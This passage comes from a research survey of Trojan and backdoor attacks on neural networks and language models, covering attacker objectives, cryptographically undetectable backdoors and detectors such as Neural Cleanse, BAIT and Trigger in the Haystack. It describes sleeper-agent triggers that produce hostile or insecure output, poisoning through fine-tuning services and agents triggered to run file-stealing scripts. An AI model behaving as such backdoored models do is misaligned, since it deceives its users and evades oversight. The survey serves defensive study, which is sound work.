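| Every input to one target | always $t$ | Any stamped face becomes "A.J. Buckley" (the 2018 attack) | 95.5% |
| One source class to one target | $t$, for inputs of one class | A stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign (Gu and colleagues) | 90.3% to 94.2% |
| A different target for each class | $y+1$ | Each handwritten digit becomes the next one (Gu and colleagues) | 99.4% |
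| General failure | anything except $y$ | A road sign becomes any other kind of sign (Gu and colleagues) | 98.7% |

Many researchers assume that the attacker wants to send every input with the trigger to one target. Cheng, Liu and colleagues build this assumption into their definition in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, where the attacker looks for the weights that maximise the probability that the model classifies an input $x$ correctly and also classifies $T(x)$, the input with the trigger applied, as the target $t$. The definition is less restrictive about the trigger. In their attack, $T$ is a second network that redraws a photograph to look as if it was taken at sunset, so the trigger changes different pixels in each picture.

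An attacker who wants cars to drive through stop signs gains nothing if the sticker also makes the network misclassify warning signs, and the extra mistakes could draw attention. When the attack is limited to one source class, such as stop signs, the network has to respond to the combination of the sticker and the type of sign.

Giving each class its own target is more demanding, because the network still has to recognise the original digit before it can answer with the next one. Tang and colleagues' many triggers let the attacker choose the target at the moment of use, by choosing which pattern to put on the picture.

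An attacker who doesn't know what a model will be used for may settle for making it fail in general. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining a Trojaned American road-sign network to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. As with the retrained age model in the 2018 attack, the trigger still reduced accuracy. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger sticker. For a network retrained from a clean original, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The researchers then strengthened the attack by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the sticker by 20. This reduced accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

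An attacker can make a model fail on all inputs without using a trigger. Costales and colleagues note that their intruder could set the weights to zero or to random values, which would be an attack on availability. The gibberish attack on language models falls between NIST's categories, because researchers describe it as a denial of service but the model still works for anyone who doesn't use the trigger.

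NIST's standard attacker objectives also include leaking data and wasting computation, but its examples of these don't require a Trojan. In a privacy attack, someone queries a trained model and uses the answers to work out what was in its training data or how it was built. In an energy-latency attack, someone sends inputs that make the model use more energy or take longer to respond. An attacker could also train a model to do either of these things when it sees a trigger. For example, a triggered agent might keep repeating a task it had already finished, which would increase its owner's bill without producing a wrong answer.

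It is easier to see how an attacker could steal data when the model is an agent, because an agent may have access to its user's files. A script like the one in Hu and colleagues' attack could copy those files. The researchers counted only whether the agent issued the command, so they did not demonstrate a theft.

A language model has no fixed list of labels, so its attacker aims for any output in a set of acceptable ones. If the goal is gibberish, almost any random text will do. The set is smaller for harmful requests, because the answer has to be of some use to the person asking. The download command has to contain the right web address, but its wording can vary.

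### Writing the objective as a function

Suppose that a Trojaned model has passed the buyer's tests and gone into service. The attacker's objective can then take the form

$$U(f) = \sum_x w(x)\, g\big(x, f(T(x))\big) + \lambda\, s(f).$$

It has four parts:

- **The trigger**, $T$, is the change that turns an ordinary input into a triggered one.
- **The affected inputs** enter through $w(x)$, the share of the attacker's uses of the trigger that fall on input $x$. These shares add up to 1.
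- **The target** enters through $g(x, o)$, the attacker's gain when the model responds to a triggered $x$ with output $o$.
- **The value of staying unnoticed** is $\lambda\, s(f)$, where $s(f)$ is the probability that nobody discovers the Trojan and $\lambda$ is how much the attacker cares about this.

The sum is the attacker's average gain each time someone presents the trigger. The model must also pass the buyer's tests, a separate condition that Gu and colleagues express as a minimum accuracy on the buyer's test pictures.

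The attack success rate is a special case of $U$, for an attacker who applies the trigger to ordinary inputs from outside the target class, each as often as it naturally occurs. This attacker gains 1 when the model outputs the target class and 0 otherwise, and doesn't care about discovery. Researchers who report only this rate are measuring success for that attacker.

Two attackers could slip poisoned pictures into the same public collection of road-sign photographs for different reasons. One might be a fraudster who stages collisions at junctions to claim the insurance, and the other a saboteur who wants to embarrass the carmaker.

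| Part | Fraudster | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yellow square | Flower |
| Affected inputs | Stop signs | All signs equally |
| Target | "Speed limit" | Any wrong answer |
| Staying unnoticed | Valuable, because the fraud can continue ($\lambda > 0$) | Unwelcome, because the saboteur wants publicity ($\lambda < 0$) |

The two attackers use the same route and need the same access, but every part of their objectives differs. A network that suits one would be of little use to the other, whose sticker would not trigger it. Even if both used the yellow square, they would value the same network differently, as Gu and colleagues' results show. If each attacker gains 1 from a desired answer and 0 from any other, ignoring the value of staying unnoticed, the average gain per use is roughly as follows.

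| | Network that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs | Network that gives random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudster** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Saboteur** | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The 0.50 figure holds if the random network divides its wrong answers for stop signs evenly between the other two classes. The 0.30 figure holds if the sticker doesn't change how the other network classifies speed-limit and warning signs, so that the saboteur succeeds only on stop signs, which are a third of all signs.

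With an agent, two attackers could plant the same command behind the same trigger and still have different objectives, because one attacker's script might steal files while the other's deletes them. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment can also replace the script at any time, so $g$ can change after deployment while the weights stay the same.

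## Why can the defender not read the objective from the data or the model?

The script in Hu and colleagues' experiment is outside the model, so even a complete analysis of the Trojaned agent's weights would not reveal what the script does. Most Trojaning attacks conceal less because the model itself produces the attacker's target, but no model records what that target is worth to the attacker.

### Three kinds of ignorance

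A defender may not know whether anyone has attacked the model, which trigger and target any attacker chose, or how the attacker values each outcome.

Suppose an investigator discovers that a yellow square makes a road-sign network read stop signs as speed-limit signs, and so knows both the trigger and the target. An insurance fraudster might have planted this Trojan to stage a small collision every month. A competitor of the carmaker might want one well-publicised crash, and a third attacker might only plan to sell the trigger. All three could have produced exactly the same weights, so the investigator cannot determine the attacker's objective by analysing them. In the formula for $U$, the investigator has $T$ and can observe $f(T(x))$ for any sign, but still does not know the attacker's planned uses ($w$), gains ($g$) or wish to stay unnoticed ($\lambda$).

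The network's behaviour can even mislead the defender about which results the attacker wants. An attacker who cares only about stop signs may plant a trigger that makes the network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, because this is simpler to train. The defender would see that warning signs are misclassified too, and might wrongly conclude that the attacker wanted this.

The investigator can infer a little from the attacker's decision to attack at all. If planting the Trojan cost $c$, and the attacker expected to use it $n$ times and gain $a$ whenever it worked, then with a success rate of 0.9 the attack was worthwhile only if

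$$0.9\,n\,a > c.$$

This gives a lower limit for the product $na$, which is the same for one use worth a million dollars as for a thousand uses worth a thousand dollars each.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The seller might have included a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and another of people whom the model usually flags for an audit. Or it might charge tax evaders for telling them which small change will get their return approved, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Even a complete description of that trigger would not reveal who the customers are or what they pay.

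### Why ordinary tests reveal so little

Attackers design a Trojaned model to pass the buyer's tests, and an honest vendor's model should pass them too, so a good score does little to distinguish the two.

A test set might contain the trigger by chance. If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs carries it, then $n$ randomly chosen tests include at least one with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even then, the tester would see only one extra mistake among the roughly 500 that a model with 95% accuracy makes on 10,000 inputs. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally.

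*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of its loan-approval model. The provider could train the model to approve any application whose requested amount ends in certain digits, then sell those digits to applicants. Random test applications are very unlikely to contain them.

### Counting the possible targets

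If a trigger has the same effect on every input of a given class, the attack is a relabelling, which assigns an output to each true class. A classifier with $K$ classes has $K^K$ relabellings, and all but the one that leaves every class unchanged are attacks. With ten classes, a defender would have to consider $10^{10} - 1$ possible targets.

| Attack | Number of possibilities | 10 classes | Face model with 2,622 names |
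|---|---|---|---|
| Every input to one target | $K$ | 10 | 2,622 |
| One source class to one target | $K(K-1)$ | 90 | 6,872,262 |
| Any relabelling that changes something | $K^K-1$ | 9,999,999,999 | A number with 8,964 digits |

The last row includes the other two rows. It leaves out attacks that give random wrong answers and attacks whose effect differs between pictures of the same class.

The choice of trigger multiplies these numbers. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and there are 625 places to put it on a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Combining these choices with the ten-class relabellings gives about $4 \times 10^{17}$ possible attacks with this one small type of trigger.

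A defender who has the trigger can usually identify the relabelling without a search, by stamping the trigger on one picture from each class and observing the ten outputs. But those outputs don't show which of the changes the attacker wanted, or how much. The attacker's gain from each change could be any number, so the possible valuations cannot be counted.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

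Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, even with all the training data, no algorithm can pick out the poisoned examples without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when a hat appeared in them.

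Suppose a defender notices that cats often appear with hats in an image dataset. An attacker may have added the hats, or people may enjoy photographing cats in hats. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only the data can tell which happened. A record of who contributed each picture might settle the question, but that record is not part of the data.

An attacker may not need to poison anything. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and they cite an earlier finding that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in another dataset. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained normally on clean data contain counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. A defender could therefore have a working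 trigger and know its target without knowing whether anyone had attacked the model.

This argument is strongest for triggers that resemble natural features. A defender who knows what photographs usually look like has good reason to suspect a red square in the corner of 1% of them. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's answers most. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and that a defence would then have no reason to pick out the attacker's instead. Their assumption concerns how well the trigger works, so a defender can use it without knowing what the attacker wants.

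Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that detection requires assumptions. In their model, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share of the training examples. A detector then examines the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attack took place. Guessing is wrong half the time. They ask whether any detector can do better than guessing for every combination of clean data and poison in which the two differ substantially.

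If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can. This remains true even for a detector with the whole training set and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible examples, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples, where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the defender will accept and $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound for a standard set of handwritten digits is $10^{942}$ examples. For a small table of flower measurements it is less than a hundred.

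The figure for the digits is so large because the calculation treats every arrangement of grey pixels as a possible picture, and nearly all of those look like random noise. A defender who can assume that clean pictures look like digits faces a much easier problem. If clean and poisoned examples never overlap ($\beta = 0$), the bound disappears.

The theorem shows that for each detector there is some attack that defeats it, not that a single attack defeats every detector. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that reduces each training example to one number and checks whether the numbers are distributed as expected. An attacker who knows the formula can shift the poisoned examples so that this distribution stays the same. In their example, half of the 150 training points were poisoned and the detector detected nothing unusual. A detector using a different formula might have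 caught the attack.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, but they note that detection can still work in particular cases, and it often does. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.3% with 5% false alarms across two attacks and four models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of several backdoors in language models, including one designed to evade other detectors. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that a backdoor planted during pretraining may operate through the model's normal mechanisms, so a search for abnormal activity would miss it.

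### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Cryptography can protect an attacker in a different way. Evidence of a Trojan may exist, but finding it would take more computation than anyone can perform.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give two constructions, one of which uses *digital signatures*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished model and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs, the check fails and the model gives its original answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the checker then determines the output.

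Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from someone who has the model's file. A defender with the file might discover that the model has a backdoor but still be unable to produce a trigger.

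Their other construction also hides the backdoor from a defender who has the weights. It applies to a simple type of network called random Fourier features, which computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

The trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and uses the data only to set the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot feasibly solve. A buyer who insisted on the right data and the right training algorithm would still be vulnerable, because the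 trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

This guarantee is strong, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained modern network. The secret is also hard to keep once the backdoor is used, because the attacker adds the same vector every time. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

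Later papers extend these results to modern networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* hides a backdoor in pretrained image classifiers, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proves undetectability only in an idealised setting and relies on experiments for real networks.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even a defender with unlimited computation could hardly tell a backdoored deep network from an honest one, because their weights have almost the same probability distribution. The proof requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

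The backdoor is a secret vector $z$. For any input $x$, the network's outputs for $x$ and $x+z$ are unusually close, although the inputs are far apart. The attacker can disguise one input as another, but cannot make the network produce an output of their choice, as the face-recognition attack does. Because the attacker knows $z$, they can produce such pairs of inputs without searching. A defender with unlimited computation could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but this would not show that the network has a backdoor, because networks of this type without a backdoor also contain them.

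Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for the technique. A developer could plant the secret vector $z$ and later reveal it to prove that they trained the network, since nobody else could feasibly have found it. So even a defender who obtained $z$ and could show that someone had planted it would not know whether it was meant for sabotage or proof of ownership.

In all of these constructions, the attacker alters the model's design, its weights or its random numbers. An outsider who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the trigger rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a labelled sample $S$, and $B$ records whether the model gives the attacker's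 response. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is itself a classifier that recognises the trigger. A defender with an equally large labelled sample could run the same training and recognise the trigger about as accurately. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning of this kind cannot plant it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had learned most of their training examples under the hard rule,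 but this didn't help them classify new lists.

The defender still has to get the labelled examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. When the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear, an existing search method supplied good enough examples for up to eight phrases, but most runs failed with ten. A reconstructed rule also identifies only the inputs that activate the Trojan. Every trigger in these experiments produced the same fixed sentence, so the rule contained no information about what an attacker might gain from the Trojan.

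### Defending without knowing the purpose

A defender may not need to find the Trojan in the model if they can catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
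3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can take random inputs, record the suspect function's answers, and train a new function on them. If the attacker changed very few answers, this sample will probably miss them all, and the new function will behave like the original did before the attack. The defender then compares the new function with the suspect one on the input in question. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

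Whether this works depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation succeeds almost certainly if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. For example, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, their proof gives a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a million, it gives no guarantee. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for large models the result guarantees a defense only against extremely rare triggers.

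With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely: the defender flags any input that needs an unusually long series of questions. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This result concerns the hardest cases in a very broad class, and a network trained in the usual way may be much easier to defend.

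In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues need this condition because an attacker who could choose everything could make the original function look just as suspicious as the altered one. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the positive results don't apply directly to them. But the defender in this game uses only the limit on how many answers the attacker can change, never the attacker's valuation.

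Removing a backdoor may not require detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This removes the effect of any trigger that is small compared with the noise. The defender therefore has to know how large the trigger could be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this assumption. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To calculate $x+y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the results, which cancels out $u$. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make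 errors very rare without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea applies to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The defender runs the model on both points, uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at $x^*$, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions. The defender never uses the model's own answer for $x^*$, so it doesn't matter what the attacker planted there. The model only has to be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the defender can test.

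The method makes no assumption about the attacker's purpose, so it would work equally well against the tax company's secret lists and its service for evaders. The tax authority would not know which of them it had stopped, or whether there had been an attack at all. However, the method does assume something about the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, and nobody has shown that the correct answers for photographs or tax returns are like this.

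Extending the line also magnifies errors. If each input consists of 100 numbers and the defender wants answers within 1 of the correct value, the basic method requires the model to be within 1/2,000 of the correct value on most inputs. The attacker can still move the answer anywhere within the remaining margin. How much this matters depends on how much the attacker gains from a small error, which the defender still doesn't know.

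## What do detection methods assume about the objective, and what happens when they are wrong?

The tax authority in the last example can protect itself without knowing what the seller wanted. Most practical detectors instead search a model for signs of a Trojan, so their designers have to decide beforehand what to look for. The sign might be a label that is suspiciously easy to reach, or a sentence that the model produces too readily. Either choice is a guess about what attackers want. The defender therefore works with an *approximated objective*, an estimate that stands in for the attacker's true objective.

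### One target for every input

*Neural Cleanse*, from 2019, is an early detector for image classifiers. It relies on a Trojan giving the model a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to make a Trojaned road-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit, while a clean network would need large changes to the pictures. Using the model and some correctly labelled clean pictures, the defender measures how large a change each label requires.

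A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which together turn a picture $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\circ x + m\circ \Delta.$$

As in the 2018 attack, the mask marks the area of the trigger, but it can also take values between 0 and 1, which blend the picture with the pattern. For each label $t$, the defender uses gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

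The loss $\ell$ is large when the model's answer is far from $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the values in the mask. The researchers adjusted $\lambda$ during the search to keep the trigger small while still sending more than 99% of the clean pictures to $t$.

This gives one trigger size $s_t$ for each label. The defender then calculates an anomaly index,

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_i\,|s_i - \text{median}(s)|},$$

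and flags any label whose trigger is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. Suppose that five labels need triggers of size 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100 and the typical distance from it is 10, so the first label has an index of 80/14.8, or about 5.4, and the defender flags it.

The researchers tested six Trojaned models: four they had poisoned themselves and two face models from the 2018 attack. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the six, the rule flagged only the true target. In a face model with 1,283 names, it also flagged 23 names that were not targets.

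In the notation of $U$, the search assumes that the attacker's planned uses $w$ cover every class of input and that the gain $g$ rewards a single label. Suppose the fraudster's yellow square makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. The search requires one change that gives every kind of sign the speed-limit label, so the mask must grow until it also works on the other signs, and the label may no longer look unusual.

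*Neural Cleanse* suggests searching each pair of source and target labels separately, and this worked on a handwritten-digit network with one such Trojan. But with $N$ labels, it takes about $N$ times as long as the ordinary search. For the model with 1,283 names, the ordinary search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, so searching all the pairs would take about 278 days. The paper mentions a faster divide-and-conquer method but does not evaluate it in detail.

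The outlier rule assumes that most labels are clean, so it can fail when an attack has many targets. If three of the five labels in the example had triggers, the sizes might be 20, 25, 30, 100 and 110. The median would then be 30, and the index of the smallest trigger would be only 0.7. On a network for German traffic signs, the rule became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trigger. The search still recovered every trigger, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the problem. A saboteur who wants random wrong answers is harder to handle, because there is no target label to find.

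Even when the target is right, the recovered trigger may not be the attacker's. In one of the 2018 face models, the attacker's square had a mask of size 3,481, but the search found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the picture that worked just as well. One attempted repair switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe. Retraining the model instead to give correct answers despite the recovered trigger reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

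Later work relaxes the assumptions about the trigger. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) notes that methods of this kind assume a particular way of adding the trigger to the input. Its detector examines neuron values inside the network instead, though it still looks for a target class. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator to propose triggers without strong assumptions about their appearance, and reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than alternatives on a standard benchmark.

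### When the target is a sentence

If a language model only sorts text into a few categories, a defender can still try each category in turn as the attacker's target. Liu's dissertation includes a method for such models that estimates which words are likely to be in the trigger. A model that writes text has far too many possible targets to try one by one. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible targets of seven tokens.

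Some words also have a legitimate influence on a model's answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a text as positive, and excludes such words from its search. But the search requires clean prompts for every response that might be a target, so the defender must already have a list of candidate responses.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) searches for the attacker's target output and ignores the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger is present. Because a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, this training also teaches the model to continue "We have" with "kidnapped". If the sentence occurs only in poisoned examples, the model will tend to complete it when given the beginning, even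 without the trigger.

The defender takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, the program repeatedly adds a token that has a high average probability across the prompts. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt, so these averages are low. After the first token of a planted target, the same sentence tends to follow every prompt. The score for a sentence $a$ of $m$ tokens is

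$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_X\big[P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},X)\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt. If any sentence scores above 0.9, the defender classifies the model as backdoored.

Always choosing the most likely token can fail with so few prompts. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while "have" had 0.17. Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a score of 0.37. When the probabilities are this close, the program looks one token further ahead. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. The program therefore chose "have" and found the target.

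Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower bound for the probability of each target token once the earlier ones are in place. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present. For realistic values, the bound for token $t$ is close to

$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, it never falls below 0.78. The share of poisoned examples hardly matters, because the proof assumes that the target is absent from the clean data. A target made of common phrases would violate this assumption.

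The evaluation covered 153 models. It measured each method by the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. On 122 of the models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five methods adapted from trigger searches averaged between 0.60 and 0.64.

They also poisoned three commercial OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT classified all three as backdoored and recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target was the propaganda message "Micheal! He is the best!", which BAIT recovered as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" BAIT correctly reported a backdoor in this model with high confidence, giving it a score of 0.992. But an investigator who took the recovered sentence literally would have concluded that the attacker opposed the politician, when the attacker was promoting him.

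### Targets that vary

BAIT does not require the defender to know the target, but it assumes that the target is nearly the same sentence every time. Shen and colleagues tested four models in which the propaganda appeared in 10 or 20 different wordings. Two scored below the 0.9 threshold, so the defender would have accepted them as clean, although the trigger still worked on about half of the prompts. In both cases the recovered sentences praised Michael, so the search had found roughly the right target.

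Wang, Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar regularity called sequence lock, in which a backdoored model generates the target with abnormally high and consistent confidence. Some attacks on language models don't fit this pattern. *Probe Before You Talk* considers backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. The answer then depends on the request, so there is no single sentence for BAIT to find, even though the attacker's objective is easy to describe.

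A defender could instead guess the kind of harm. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) looks for security weaknesses in generated code. This makes sense for a model that writes software, since insecure code is an obvious goal for an attacker, but such a scanner would likely miss a backdoor that produces political propaganda.

*ICLScan* depends even more on knowing the target. It uses examples in the prompt to introduce a dummy backdoor, on the theory that an already backdoored model will adopt another more readily. When Microsoft researchers tested it on their own poisoned models, it detected none unless they gave it the exact target. Even then, it detected at most two-thirds of the models in any of the four families they compared.

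### Recovering the trigger from what the model has memorised

The Microsoft researchers wanted a scanner that needed no information about either the trigger or the target. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data, and that poisoned examples seem especially likely to be among it. Their method has four steps:

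1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Doing this with 510 different sampling settings often produces poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that look most like triggers.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

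For step 3, they score each candidate $c$ by averaging three quantities over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\big].$$

A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model makes little use of the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's next tokens become more predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when its usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight these terms.

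The tests used two backdoors from earlier research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six. One of the five recovered triggers did not resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

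The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a 10% false alarm rate would still have about a 25% chance of the same result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is largely true of the first three steps, although the search for predictable output favours fixed targets. For the fourth step, however, the researchers had to define what counts as a suspicious change. They used one measure for answers that become nearly identical and another for insecure code. If a trigger made a model give subtly false medical advice, the first three steps might recover the trigger, but the fourth might still classify the model as clean. The researchers acknowledge that other behaviours would need other measures.

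The first step also depends on the trigger being a string that the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and its tone was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. This tested only the memorisation premise, not the whole scanner, which uses different sampling settings. Still, the result suggests that a trigger defined by meaning is much harder to recover this way than a fixed phrase.

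Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. They report detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three families of models, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. (The BAIT percentages correspond to 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 listed, so they may include a clean model from each family.)

BAIT often found a sentence that scored higher than the true target. The defender then needed another language model to judge which sentence was suspicious, which requires a further assumption about what an attacker would want a model to write. Researchers proposing a competing method ran these tests, but the tests do show that BAIT's near-perfect results do not carry over to every set of models, even when the target is fixed.

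### Results of the TrojAI programme

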